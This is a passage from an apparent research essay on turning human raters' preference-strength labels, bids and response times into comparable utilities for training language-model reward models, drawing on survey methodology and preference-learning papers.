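| First label | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

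Strong preferences persisted more often than weak ones, as we would expect if the labels order a person's preferences by strength. But the sample is very small. Even if we treat all 75 judgments as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the judgments came from only ten people.

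The test also counted only the direction of a preference. Someone who moved from "much better" to "slightly better" for the same response counted as consistent, so the results don't show whether strength was stable. For about a quarter of the "much better" choices, the rater no longer preferred the same response three days later. Some of these raters may have switched to the other response, while others may have decided that the two were about the same. In either case, a sum that weighted their first label heavily would have relied on a preference that did not last three days.

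In Kirk and colleagues' data, two models sometimes gave the same person identical responses to the same prompt. In 44 such cases, the person's two scores differed by an average of 5.8 points out of 100, with a median difference of 1. In 40 other cases, different people rated the same response to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people who typed "hello" and received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it scores ranging from 21 to 100.

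These two averages aren't quite comparable. People usually rated the duplicates together, so the 5.8 points reflect how precisely someone can place a slider, not how stable their opinions are over time. Many of the shared prompts were greetings, and a range tends to widen as more people rate the same response. Even so, the gap is large. A standard greeting is unlikely to matter several times as much to one person as to another, so at least some of the gap probably comes from how people use the slider.

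### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, but much of it seems to come from taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, on which raters chose different responses, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight. In MultiPref, four raters compare each pair and mark their preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues calculated the strength of each preference from the rater's separate helpfulness scores, counting a difference of at least 2 points as significant.

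Raters' preferences diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred one response and at least one other rater significantly preferred the other.

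Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
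| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

The remaining causes each accounted for 5 percent or less. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters, and their classifications agreed only moderately, with kappas just below 0.6. Still, length and format were much more common causes than errors in both datasets.

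Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake, as when Ana wants a short answer and Ben wants a long one. Dropping contested pairs, as Nvidia did, therefore probably removes many real differences in taste along with the mistakes.

### Agreement without a common unit

High agreement between raters shows that their labels depend on the responses and not on chance or mood. It doesn't show how to convert one rater's utilities into another's, because rescaling Ben's utilities and cutpoints together changes neither his labels nor his kappa with Ana. Low agreement isn't evidence against a common unit either, since Ana and Ben might have opposite preferences of equal strength.

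HelpSteer3 shows that groups of raters can agree among themselves and still use the scale differently. Two companies supplied its raters. Scale AI's raters handled general, science and coding questions, and most often rated one response "better" than the other. Translated's raters handled questions in languages other than English and gave more hedged answers, so their averaged labels clustered around zero. After filtering, kappa was at least 0.89 for each of Scale AI's three groups of questions and 0.857 for Translated's questions.

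In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual questions may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between responses. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Scale AI's raters also labeled HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels clustered around zero, and the coding questions drew strong labels even though they came from the same source as the multilingual ones. If training did play a part, differences in how employers train raters would be enough to make one group seem to care more than another.

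Confidence is easier to put on a common scale than preference strength. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers found a confidence threshold for each rater above which they expected the rater to agree with them 80 percent of the time. If Ana's threshold is 8 and Ben's is 6, her 8 and his 6 mark the same level of reliability. This works because every rater is compared with the researchers' own choices, and no comparable standard exists for how much Ana wants a response.

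The same study shows how a shared standard can develop. The researchers told new raters which summary they themselves had chosen and why, and did not keep raters who agreed with them too rarely. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed together. This training is sensible for judging whether a summary is accurate, but if the aim were to learn what each rater wanted, it would teach raters to report something other than their own preferences.

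### Rescaling labels from written explanations

A rater's explanation may show what the rater meant by a label. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, asked eight crowdworkers to judge whether answers to questions about news articles were complete. The workers chose among "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all", and explained each choice. GPT-4 then used the label, the explanation and a scoring rubric to convert each judgment into a score from 0 to 100. The rubric took off 5 to 30 points for missing minor details, for example, and at least 40 for a missing major point.

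To test the scores, three experts used the same rubric to rescale 145 of the workers' judgments.

| Way of turning labels into scores | Average distance from the experts' scores |
|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 10.1 points |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4's average score for each label, with the rubric | 8.4 points |
| GPT-4's score for each explanation, with the rubric | 8.1 points |

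The method came closer to the experts' average than the fixed scores did, and about as close as the experts came to one another. But most of the improvement came from choosing better numbers for the four labels. Reading each worker's explanation separately reduced the error only from 8.4 to 8.1 points. For "missing major" labels, the fixed scores were closer to the experts, with an error of 12.8 points against 14.4 for the full method. A more recent model might make better use of the explanations.

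Agreement between workers hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues welcome this because they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion. But a rank correlation depends only on how each worker orders the answers. If Ben scored every answer 20 points lower than Ana, their correlation would be the same as if their scores were identical. The correlation therefore can't show whether rescaling put the workers on one scale.

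Wadhwa and colleagues also assume that each question has a true answer that workers can identify in the article, so the rubric has something definite to measure. Explanations could help measure strength of preference too, if raters wrote about what they had at stake. Ana might explain that she needed the right dose for a patient, and Ben that he had a bet to settle. A language model could use this to score her "much better" above his, but someone would first have to write a rubric that sets how many points a patient's safety is worth compared with a bet.

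## Survey research on whether people use rating scales alike

Economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied the problem of private scales for decades, because they often ask people to rate their own happiness, health or influence and then compare the answers. Taking those answers at face value can lead to large mistakes. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from Amartya Sen. People in the Indian state of Kerala lived longer than other Indians but reported the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives were short and medical care was poor, reported the least. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans.

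Surveys face the same two problems as strength labels: people may not share a scale, and its steps may be unequal.

### Response styles

Some people favor certain parts of a rating scale whatever the question, a habit psychologists call a response style. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, list the four styles that researchers have studied most: acquiescence (giving high ratings), disacquiescence (giving low ratings), extreme responding (preferring the ends of the scale) and midpoint responding (staying near the middle).

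The simplest way to remove a response style is to subtract each person's average rating from their answers and divide by the standard deviation of those answers. But this also removes real differences between people. If Ana rates ten parts of her life between 80 and 90 because her life is going well, and Ben rates his between 30 and 40 because his isn't, the correction makes them look equally well off.

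Researchers can also measure the habit with unrelated questions, such as a random selection from personality questionnaires. If Ana's ratings are high there too, they lower her life satisfaction score. This works only if her rating habits are the sole connection between those answers and her life satisfaction score. Benjamin and colleagues think this will rarely be true, because life satisfaction is related to most of what surveys ask about.

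On a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", a rater who tends to pick one end will favour either the first response or the second. Developers can cancel this bias on average by randomising the order of the responses. Extreme responding is harder to deal with because it makes all of a rater's preferences look strong, as they would if the rater cared a great deal.

### Anchoring vignettes

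King and colleagues proposed measuring people's rating habits with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that are the same for every respondent. Respondents rate these people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. In one set of vignettes, about political influence, every character lacks clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks certain to win. In Jane's case, an opposition party has made the same promise but is sure to lose. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

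The method has three steps.

1. Respondents say how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, on a five-point scale from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say".
2. They answer the same question about each imaginary person.
3. Researchers replace each self-rating with its position among that respondent's own ratings of the vignettes. With these three vignettes, a self-rating below Moses becomes 1, level with Moses becomes 2, between Moses and Jane becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for a rating above Alison.

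Suppose Ana and Ben both rate themselves as having "some say". Ana rates Moses as having "little say" and Jane "a lot of say", so her corrected score is 3. Ben rates Jane as having "little say" and Alison "a lot of say", so his corrected score is 5. Although they chose the same words for themselves, Ben has more influence by the standard of the vignettes.

King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents appeared to have more say in government than the Mexicans. The correction reversed this. Of the Chinese respondents, 40 percent rated their own influence below that of Moses.

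The corrected scores contain only ordinal information. King and colleagues also describe a simplified version for continuous ratings that gives cardinal information. It assumes that people differ only in how far they shift and stretch the scale:

corrected rating = (own rating − low vignette) / (high vignette − low vignette)

If Ana rates the two vignettes 40 and 80 and herself 70, her corrected rating is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.75. If Ben rates them 20 and 40 and himself 35, his is (35 − 20)/(40 − 20), also 0.75. Ben uses half as much of the scale as Ana, and dividing by the gap between the vignettes cancels that difference.

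Both versions need two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. It fails if someone who feels inferior to the people in the vignettes requires more influence to rate himself as having "a lot of say" than to rate them that way. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level in a given vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some respondents think a vignette is about influence through elections and others think it is about personal connections.

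The economist Angus Deaton doubted that vignettes mean the same to everyone. According to Benjamin and colleagues, he argued that people may differ in their empathy for the imaginary person, or fill in missing details from their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues' data give this worry some support. People's average ratings of vignettes correlated at 0.39 with their average ratings of their own lives, compared with 0.12 for ratings of pictures unrelated to well-being. The higher correlation may arise because vignettes better measure how people use well-being scales. But if happy people rate vignettes highly because they imagine their own happy lives in them, the correction removes some of their real happiness from their ratings.

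Benjamin and colleagues told respondents to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same. In a follow-up survey, they asked about other people's lives and left out that instruction, and the correlations were nearly identical. They take this to suggest that people fill in unstated details from their own lives to a similar extent with or without the instruction.

### Calibration questions

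The pictures were part of a broader method. Benjamin and colleagues define a calibration question as one whose true answer should be the same for every respondent, on a scale without physical units. Some calibration questions are vignettes. Others ask how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is, or how large a region is on the map of a fictional continent. These visual questions leave much less room than vignettes for people to interpret them based on their own lives.

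In 2022, 3,358 American online workers who had passed the quality checks answered 9 picture questions, 9 vignette questions and 33 questions about their own well-being. They gave every answer on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible"). One person's answers were close to a straight-line function of another's once the researchers allowed for random error. They therefore described each person by two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher:

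rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (average person's rating − 60)

The shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95 percent of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. If an average person would rate one situation 60 and another 70, someone with a stretcher of 0.4 would rate them 4 points apart, and someone with a stretcher of 1.6 would rate them 16 points apart. The shifter doesn't affect this difference, because it moves both ratings equally. A preference-utilitarian sum adds up differences, so the shifter distorts it little, but the person with the larger stretcher would count four times as much as the other for the same improvement.

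The stretcher is also stable over time. Nearly 90 percent of its variance persisted when people answered again, typically seven weeks later, compared with 55 percent for the shifter. Age, income, education and other measured traits explained only 14 percent of the variance in stretchers, so adjusting for a person's demographic group would miss most of the variation.

To check the method, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. If the ratings followed actual height perfectly, the standardised slope between the two would be 1. The slope was 0.49 before adjusting for scale use and 0.85 afterwards. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Some of this improvement probably comes from removing random error, because the adjusted slope uses an estimate of the spread of ratings without that error. Still, the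 improvement is good evidence that the method removes distortions in how people report something measurable.

Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, called the study a major methodological innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The correction is also incomplete. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question, and the rest depends on the question's subject. They do not call the adjusted ratings "true" well-being, and they describe a comparable scale as "necessary but not sufficient" for comparing the welfare of groups.

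### Why averages can reverse

Averages can mislead even if everyone uses a scale identically. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue this about surveys in which people call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". These answers give only ordinal information. The table shows averages calculated for two ways of measuring happiness, using an example from the paper's 2014 draft.

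| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Average, if happiness is normally distributed | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average, if low levels are stretched apart | −0.75 | −0.77 |

For the first average, we place the cutpoints between the three answers at 0 and 1 and find the normal distribution that fits each group. Group B has the higher average. For the second, we replace each level of happiness h with −e^(−2h). A happier person still gets a higher number, but differences among unhappy people now count for more. Happiness in group B is more spread out, so B has more very unhappy people, and group A now has the higher average. Both measures fit the survey answers equally well. Bond and Lang prove that such a reversal is always possible unless the two groups have the same spread.

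The same argument applies to strength labels, since scoring the top label 6 instead of 3 reversed the total in the earlier example of Ana's three responses.

Bond and Lang tested nine well-known findings, including how happiness varies with income, marriage and disability, and could reverse all of them by stretching the scale, though some needed much more stretching than others. They also tested whether groups share cutpoints, which requires at least four possible answers (Bond and Lang's empirical appendix, 2018). They set the lowest two cutpoints to 0 and 1 in every group and checked whether the next one fell in the same place. They rejected the hypothesis that it did in every case they tested.

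That result depends on happiness following a normal distribution or a simple transformation of one. The test would also not detect that one group's cutpoints were all twice as far apart as another's, because setting two of them to 0 and 1 removes that difference. It can provide evidence against shared cutpoints, but a group that passed it might still have a different unit.

### Evidence that ratings are close to linear

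Bond and Lang show what could happen under any transformation that preserves order. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that we should instead ask how close ratings come to being cardinal, since they may be useful without being exactly cardinal.

One way to test whether people use rating scales alike is to see what they do after giving a rating. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations of people in Germany, the UK and Australia. They found that people who gave lower ratings were more likely to take "get-me-out-of-here actions" later, such as leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. The relation was close to linear, so a fall from 8 to 7 raised the chance of leaving by about as much as a fall from 4 to 3.

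This makes it hard to dismiss the numbers as arbitrary. The simplest explanation is that the points on the scale are roughly evenly spaced and that people act in proportion to the strength of their feelings, though an uneven scale and an uneven response to feelings could cancel out and produce the same pattern. The pattern also comes from many people's answers combined, so it could hide large differences in how individuals stretch the scale. In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser suggests checking next whether the relation differs between men and women or between age groups. The scales seem to work less well for some feelings. *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* describes existing pain ratings as inaccurate and hard to compare between individuals.

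In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur had 1,127 people in the US and UK rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then arrange the eleven points along a line to show how they had understood the gaps between them (*Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, 2026). Kaiser and Lepinteur measured unevenness with a number C, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line.

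Kaiser and Lepinteur found an average C of 0.17 in their preferred analysis, in which about 36 percent of people said they had wanted equal gaps. Other methods mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly non-linear, but on an eleven-point scale, a C of 0.17 means that the standard deviation of the gaps is about half the average gap. Neighbouring gaps can therefore be quite unequal, even if the scale as a whole is close to a straight line.

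Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran 1,610 regressions from 73 published papers on well-being. They could reverse the sign of about 60 percent of the estimates if they allowed any transformation that preserved order, and 25 percent if they allowed only transformations no more uneven than the average they had measured. Among the main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, almost none reversed. So Bond and Lang are right that reversals are possible, but most well-supported findings would keep their sign under realistic differences in spacing.

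The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. For example, the income needed to make up for being unemployed changed substantially even with realistic spacing between scale points. A utilitarian sum of strength labels similarly depends on how much a significant preference counts relative to a slight one.

Kaiser and Lepinteur set aside whether different people's scales are comparable. Everyone in their survey spaced the points along a line of the same length, so the answers don't show whether one person's line covers more satisfaction than another's.

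### Shared test pairs for strength labels

Developers could use response pairs as vignettes. They would give every rater the same few pairs, mixed in with the ordinary work, and use the answers to translate one rater's labels into another's.

| Flaw in the worse response | Ana's label for the other response | Ben's label for the other response |
|---|---|---|
| A misplaced comma | Slightly better | Negligibly better |
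| A missing step | Better | Slightly better |
| A wrong result | Significantly better | Better |

If Ana calls a response in a new pair "better" and Ben calls it "slightly better", they have both rated the difference as equal to the one the missing step makes, so the developer can treat the two labels as equal. If raters used sliders instead of labels, the developer could estimate a stretcher for each rater, and the persistence that Benjamin and colleagues found suggests that the estimate might stay useful for weeks.

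For this to work, raters would have to perceive the same difference in each test pair. That is plausible when one answer contains a wrong result that everyone notices, but much less so when one answer is longer, because Ana may like the detail and Ben may find it tedious. The best test pairs therefore contain clear errors. But Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed more often about length and format, so the developer would have to assume that Ben is as sparing with strong labels when he judges style as when he judges errors. Raters would also have to treat the test pairs like any others, which they may not do if they recognise them.

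If the labels are judgments of quality, a successful correction gives raters a common unit of quality. As with the nurse and the man settling a bet, it doesn't show how much the differences in quality matter to each rater.

Ana's stronger labels in the table could mean that she cares more about every flaw, or only that she uses stronger words. If she cares more, the correction could make the sum worse, because treating her "better" as equal to Ben's "slightly better" would remove a difference that a preference-utilitarian sum should include.

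Picture questions could help tell these cases apart. Raters could say how much darker one circle is than another, a question in which nobody has a stake. If Ana chose stronger labels there too, some of her strong language would probably be habit. But the developer would have to assume that she rates her preferences the way she rates circles, and the evidence for that is limited. Benjamin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how widely people spread their ratings of pictures and of their own lives. Even a perfect correction for habit would rely on List's sameness assumption.

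## Measuring strength by money, response time or direct comparison

Raters can describe in words how strongly they prefer a response, but researchers have also asked them how much they would pay for the better response and timed how long they take to choose. Another proposal is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. Dollars and seconds look more promising than words as a common unit, because Ana and Ben can disagree about what "better" means but not about how much ten dollars is.

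### Why order alone cannot identify the best model

The case for asking about money starts from the theorem mentioned earlier, that ordinal feedback alone can't guarantee selecting the most preferred model. Whitfill and Slocum prove this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* using only two models and two prompts.

1. Model 1 gives the better response to a question about a drug dose, and model 2 gives the better response to a request for a birthday rhyme. The models are otherwise identical.
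2. A person who cares more about the dose prefers model 1 overall, and a person who cares more about the rhyme prefers model 2.
3. Both people choose the same response on each prompt, so their comparisons produce identical data.
4. An algorithm that sees only this data must select the same model for both people, so it selects the wrong one for one of them.

The theorem is about data that record order and nothing else. How often raters waver can still carry some information about strength.

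Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. If Ana would pay $20 for the right dose and $1 for the better rhyme, model 1 is worth $19 more to her than model 2. Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough data of this kind identifies the best model, as long as a dollar is worth the same to the rater however much she has already spent.

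Their method fits the reward gap to the bid with a squared-error loss. If w is the bid and Δ is the reward gap, then

penalty = (Δ − w)²

The penalty is zero when the gap equals the bid, so the bid is a target for the gap, unlike a margin. Squared error also treats disagreement between raters differently from the losses for verbal labels. Suppose three raters would each pay $1 for A instead of B, and two would each pay $3 for B instead of A. The best-fitting gap is the average bid, (1 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 3) / 5 = −0.6. Multiplying by the number of raters gives −3, which equals the preference-utilitarian sum if a dollar stands for the same amount of utility in every bid.

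Whitfill and Slocum also show how far one person's scores can change without changing that person's ranking of models. We can add a different constant to the scores on each prompt, but we have to multiply all the scores by the same number. This is unit comparability, with prompts in place of people. Money satisfies it for Ana, because her dollar is worth the same to her whichever response she spends it on. The proof doesn't establish whether a dollar is worth the same to Ana as to Ben. It doesn't need to, because Whitfill and Slocum are trying to satisfy only the developer's ranking of models and don't claim to add up the preferences of different people.

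### Experiments with stated bids

Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected 25,000 judgments. They compared DPO, which uses only the choices, with CDPO, a version that fits the bids. Their three experiments differ in how much of the data came from real people.

The first experiment used real raters and two models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. The raters also chose a response to each prompt and stated a bid. Each training method then set a single number, the weight on one model relative to the other. CDPO gave the preferred model more weight than the other in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29 percent.

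The two methods selected different models in only 48 of those cases. CDPO was right in 44 of them and DPO in 16, counting both as right when the rater was indifferent. This implies 12 ties, 32 cases in which only CDPO was right and 4 in which only DPO was. The result is good evidence that the bids contain information about preference strength, though CDPO's advantage may be somewhat inflated because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded one that had given promising results. The experiment tests adding bids across prompts, so it doesn't show whether adding them across people makes sense.

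In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the raters. It supplied the exact difference in reward for each pair and also scored the results. CDPO reached an average reward 50 percent higher than DPO's, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This suggests how valuable measurements of strength would be if they were perfect, which people's measurements are not.

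In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with about 7 billion parameters on the real bids. They had no direct measure of which finished model people preferred, so they used several indirect ones.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters' choices on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by bid | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
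| Agreement on pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO got only slightly more pairs right than DPO, but it did better on the pairs that raters would pay more for and worse on matters of style, as the theory predicts. The sizes of these differences are less reliable because the figures varied widely with β, the setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO's agreement rose to 65.0 percent while DPO's was 50.0, and at 0.25 both fell to 34.0. CDPO stayed ahead on the bid-weighted measure at all three settings.

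### Why a dollar is not a unit of utility

Only one of the five raters bid on each pair in the training data. A rater who bids high therefore has more influence on the finished model than one who bids low. This is a calibration problem if all five are estimating what an improvement is worth to the developer, but an interpersonal comparison if the bids reflect how much each rater cares.

Suppose Ana would pay $10 to get A instead of B, and Ben would pay $2 to get B instead of A. A bid is a ratio:

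bid = utility difference / utility of one more dollar

Ana may bid more than Ben because she cares more about the response or because she cares less about the money. If she earns $100,000 a year and Ben earns $20,000, whether her higher bid reflects a stronger preference depends on how quickly the value of a dollar to a person falls as their income rises.

| Assumption about an extra dollar | Ben's $2, in Ana's dollars | Result |
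|---|---|---|
| Worth the same to both | 2 | A wins by 8 |
| Worth 5 times as much to Ben (value falls in proportion to income) | 10 | Tie |
| Worth 25 times as much to Ben (value falls with the square of income) | 50 | B wins by 40 |

We can't tell from the bids which row is right. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 25, including his utility from money, both halves of the ratio grow by the same factor and he still bids $2. When we add up dollars, we are in effect choosing the first row. Greaves and Lederman raised this objection to judging policies by whether the winners could compensate the losers.

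We could still settle some cases without choosing a row. If Ana had bid $100, A would win in all three rows, as in Sen's partial comparisons. But the wealth of a language model's users can differ by much more than fivefold, and we can settle fewer cases when the range of exchange rates is wider.

A better questionnaire wouldn't remove the effect of wealth. Economists who study what people say they would pay treat sensitivity to income as a sign that the answers are valid. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies their tests to language models, lists it as one of three predictions from economic theory, along with sensitivity to the price and to the quantity offered. So Ben's bid should rise if he gets richer, even if he cares no more about the response than before.

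Whitfill and Slocum's raters also never paid anything, so they lost nothing by exaggerating their bids. A hypothetical bid therefore has some of the weaknesses of a verbal label. If Ana doubles her bids and Ben reports his honestly, her preferences count twice as much as they should. Exaggeration would be harmless if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, since the ranking of the totals wouldn't change. An ideal test would sometimes charge raters and give them the response, but this is hard to arrange for language models. Whitfill and Slocum point to findings in experimental economics that hypothetical and real bids don't differ greatly.

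For some of the judgments in the dataset, Whitfill and Slocum didn't use money but gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and asked raters to value other improvements relative to it. This avoids the problem of unequal wealth. It would give raters a common unit only if they all used the same reference improvement and we agreed to count that improvement equally for everyone, which is the kind of moral stipulation List described. Dividing each rater's bids by their standard deviation would also remove the effect of differences in wealth, but it would remove differences in how much raters care too.

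### What the speed of a choice can show

Response times avoid some of these problems, because raters don't have to put a number on anything. People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews evidence for this from tasks as different as saying which of two numbers is larger, picking a favourite colour and choosing between gambles. People spend the most time on the choices that matter least to them, probably because it takes longer to discover that two options are nearly equal than to recognise a clear preference.

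Response times can therefore reveal preferences that choices alone don't. Suppose Ana slowly chooses C over A and quickly chooses C over B. Her preference for C is probably weaker in the first case, so A is closer to C in value than B is. She should therefore prefer A to B, even though she has never compared them.

Response times can also show that someone prefers, on average, the option they choose less often. Suppose someone chooses between A and B 100 times, and their feelings fluctuate. A seems better by 1 on 60 occasions, and B seems better by 3 on the other 40. They choose A 60 percent of the time, but on average they prefer B by 0.6. Their choices of B would be quicker because the preference is stronger on those occasions.

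Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a precise test. Suppose someone chooses A with probability p, where p is above one half. Let F_A(t) be the share of A choices made within time t, and F_B(t) the share of B choices. A is at least as good as B on average if

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every t

Within any time limit, there must be at least as many choices of A as of B. If 18 of the 60 choices of A and 32 of the 40 choices of B come within two seconds, the test is not met. The test doesn't assume any particular pattern of noise, only that larger differences in utility always produce faster choices.

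If we also assume that the fluctuations are symmetric around their average, response times can rank the strengths of different preferences too. The right measure is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the times for the option the person usually chooses, where p is the proportion of the time they choose it, rather than the mean or median time. If Ana chooses C over A 80 percent of the time, we take the time within which she makes the fastest quarter of her choices of C, since 0.2/0.8 is 0.25. If she chooses C over B 60 percent of the time, we take the time for the fastest two thirds. By symmetry, her momentary preference for C exceeds twice its average as often as it falls below zero, so this percentile is the time she takes when her preference is twice its average strength. A shorter time means a stronger preference.

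The same mathematics applies if the 100 choices come from 100 different people. Sixty people might each prefer A by 1 while 40 prefer B by 3, and quick choices by the minority would then suggest that the minority cares more. But this inference requires the link between strength and speed to be the same for everyone, which is List's sameness assumption applied to response time.

### Estimating a utilitarian average from response times

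Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this idea to estimate the average strength of preference in a group of anonymous raters. Of these methods, theirs is the most direct attempt to compute a utilitarian total. The paper cites a result from social choice theory that Arrow's impossibility theorem depends on the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people, and proposes response time as a way to compare them.

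The method relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A rater gathers evidence about two responses, and the running total drifts towards the preferred one while also moving up and down at random. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in utility between the responses. The rater decides when the total reaches a threshold, b in one direction or −b in the other. If the noise has a standard size of 1, then

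P(rater chooses the preferred response) = σ(2bv)

average response time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. At b = 1, a rater whose utility difference is 0.5 makes the preferred choice 73 percent of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. A rater whose difference is 2 makes it 98 percent of the time and takes 0.48.

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. It contains only the product of b and v, so choices alone don't show whether a rater has strong preferences or is just careful. Response times separate the two, because a careful rater takes longer. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice according to how long it took, then average the weighted choices. They prove that the result converges on the true average utility difference, even if each rater makes only one choice and b isn't known in advance. The method estimates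 b from the fastest responses, because the shortest possible time to reach the threshold depends mainly on how far away it is.

The proof assumes that every rater has the same b. Echenique and colleagues state this assumption, compare it to assuming equal noise in the Bradley-Terry model, and acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt a reward model to new types of people, makes a similar assumption by setting the thresholds at ½ and −½ for everyone.

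If each rater made many timed choices, we could estimate each rater's threshold, but we would still be assuming that everyone has the same amount of noise. The table shows Ana and two different accounts of Ben.

| | Ana | Ben, with a noise of 1 | Ben, with a noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility difference | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of choosing the preferred response | 88% | 88% | 88% |
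| Average response time | 0.76 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose Ana and Ben choose equally consistently, but Ben takes four times as long. Ben might care half as much as Ana and be more careful, or he might care exactly as much but have more noise and a higher threshold. Both explanations predict the same choices and the same distribution of times, because doubling Ben's utilities, threshold and noise together changes nothing we can observe. We can therefore use response times to estimate how large a utility difference is relative to noise, which we can't do from choices alone, but not to measure different people's utilities in a common unit.

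Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment on the same day and a larger one up to a year later. They fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, averaged the results to get a target, and then tried to recover that target from a pooled anonymous sample. On a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, their method reached about 0.998, while a Bradley-Terry model that ignored response time levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994.

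This supports the claim that response times help to recover an average from anonymous data, though the gain is small. It is not evidence that the average compares people correctly. The target adds up one fitted model per person, each in units of that person's own noise, so it already treats those units as equal. The similarity measure also depends only on how people weigh money against delay, not on the overall scale of the estimate.

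Response times from real annotation work may be much harder to use. A rater who spends three minutes on a pair may be struggling to choose between the answers, may read slowly, or may have taken a break. The basic model doesn't include reading time, although extended versions do.

### Ranking strengths within one rater's work

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also relies on the drift-diffusion model, and argues that response times let a reward model learn from fewer comparisons. *ResponseRank*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, needs only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by a single rater.

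The method works as follows.

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which speed should mean roughly the same thing.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
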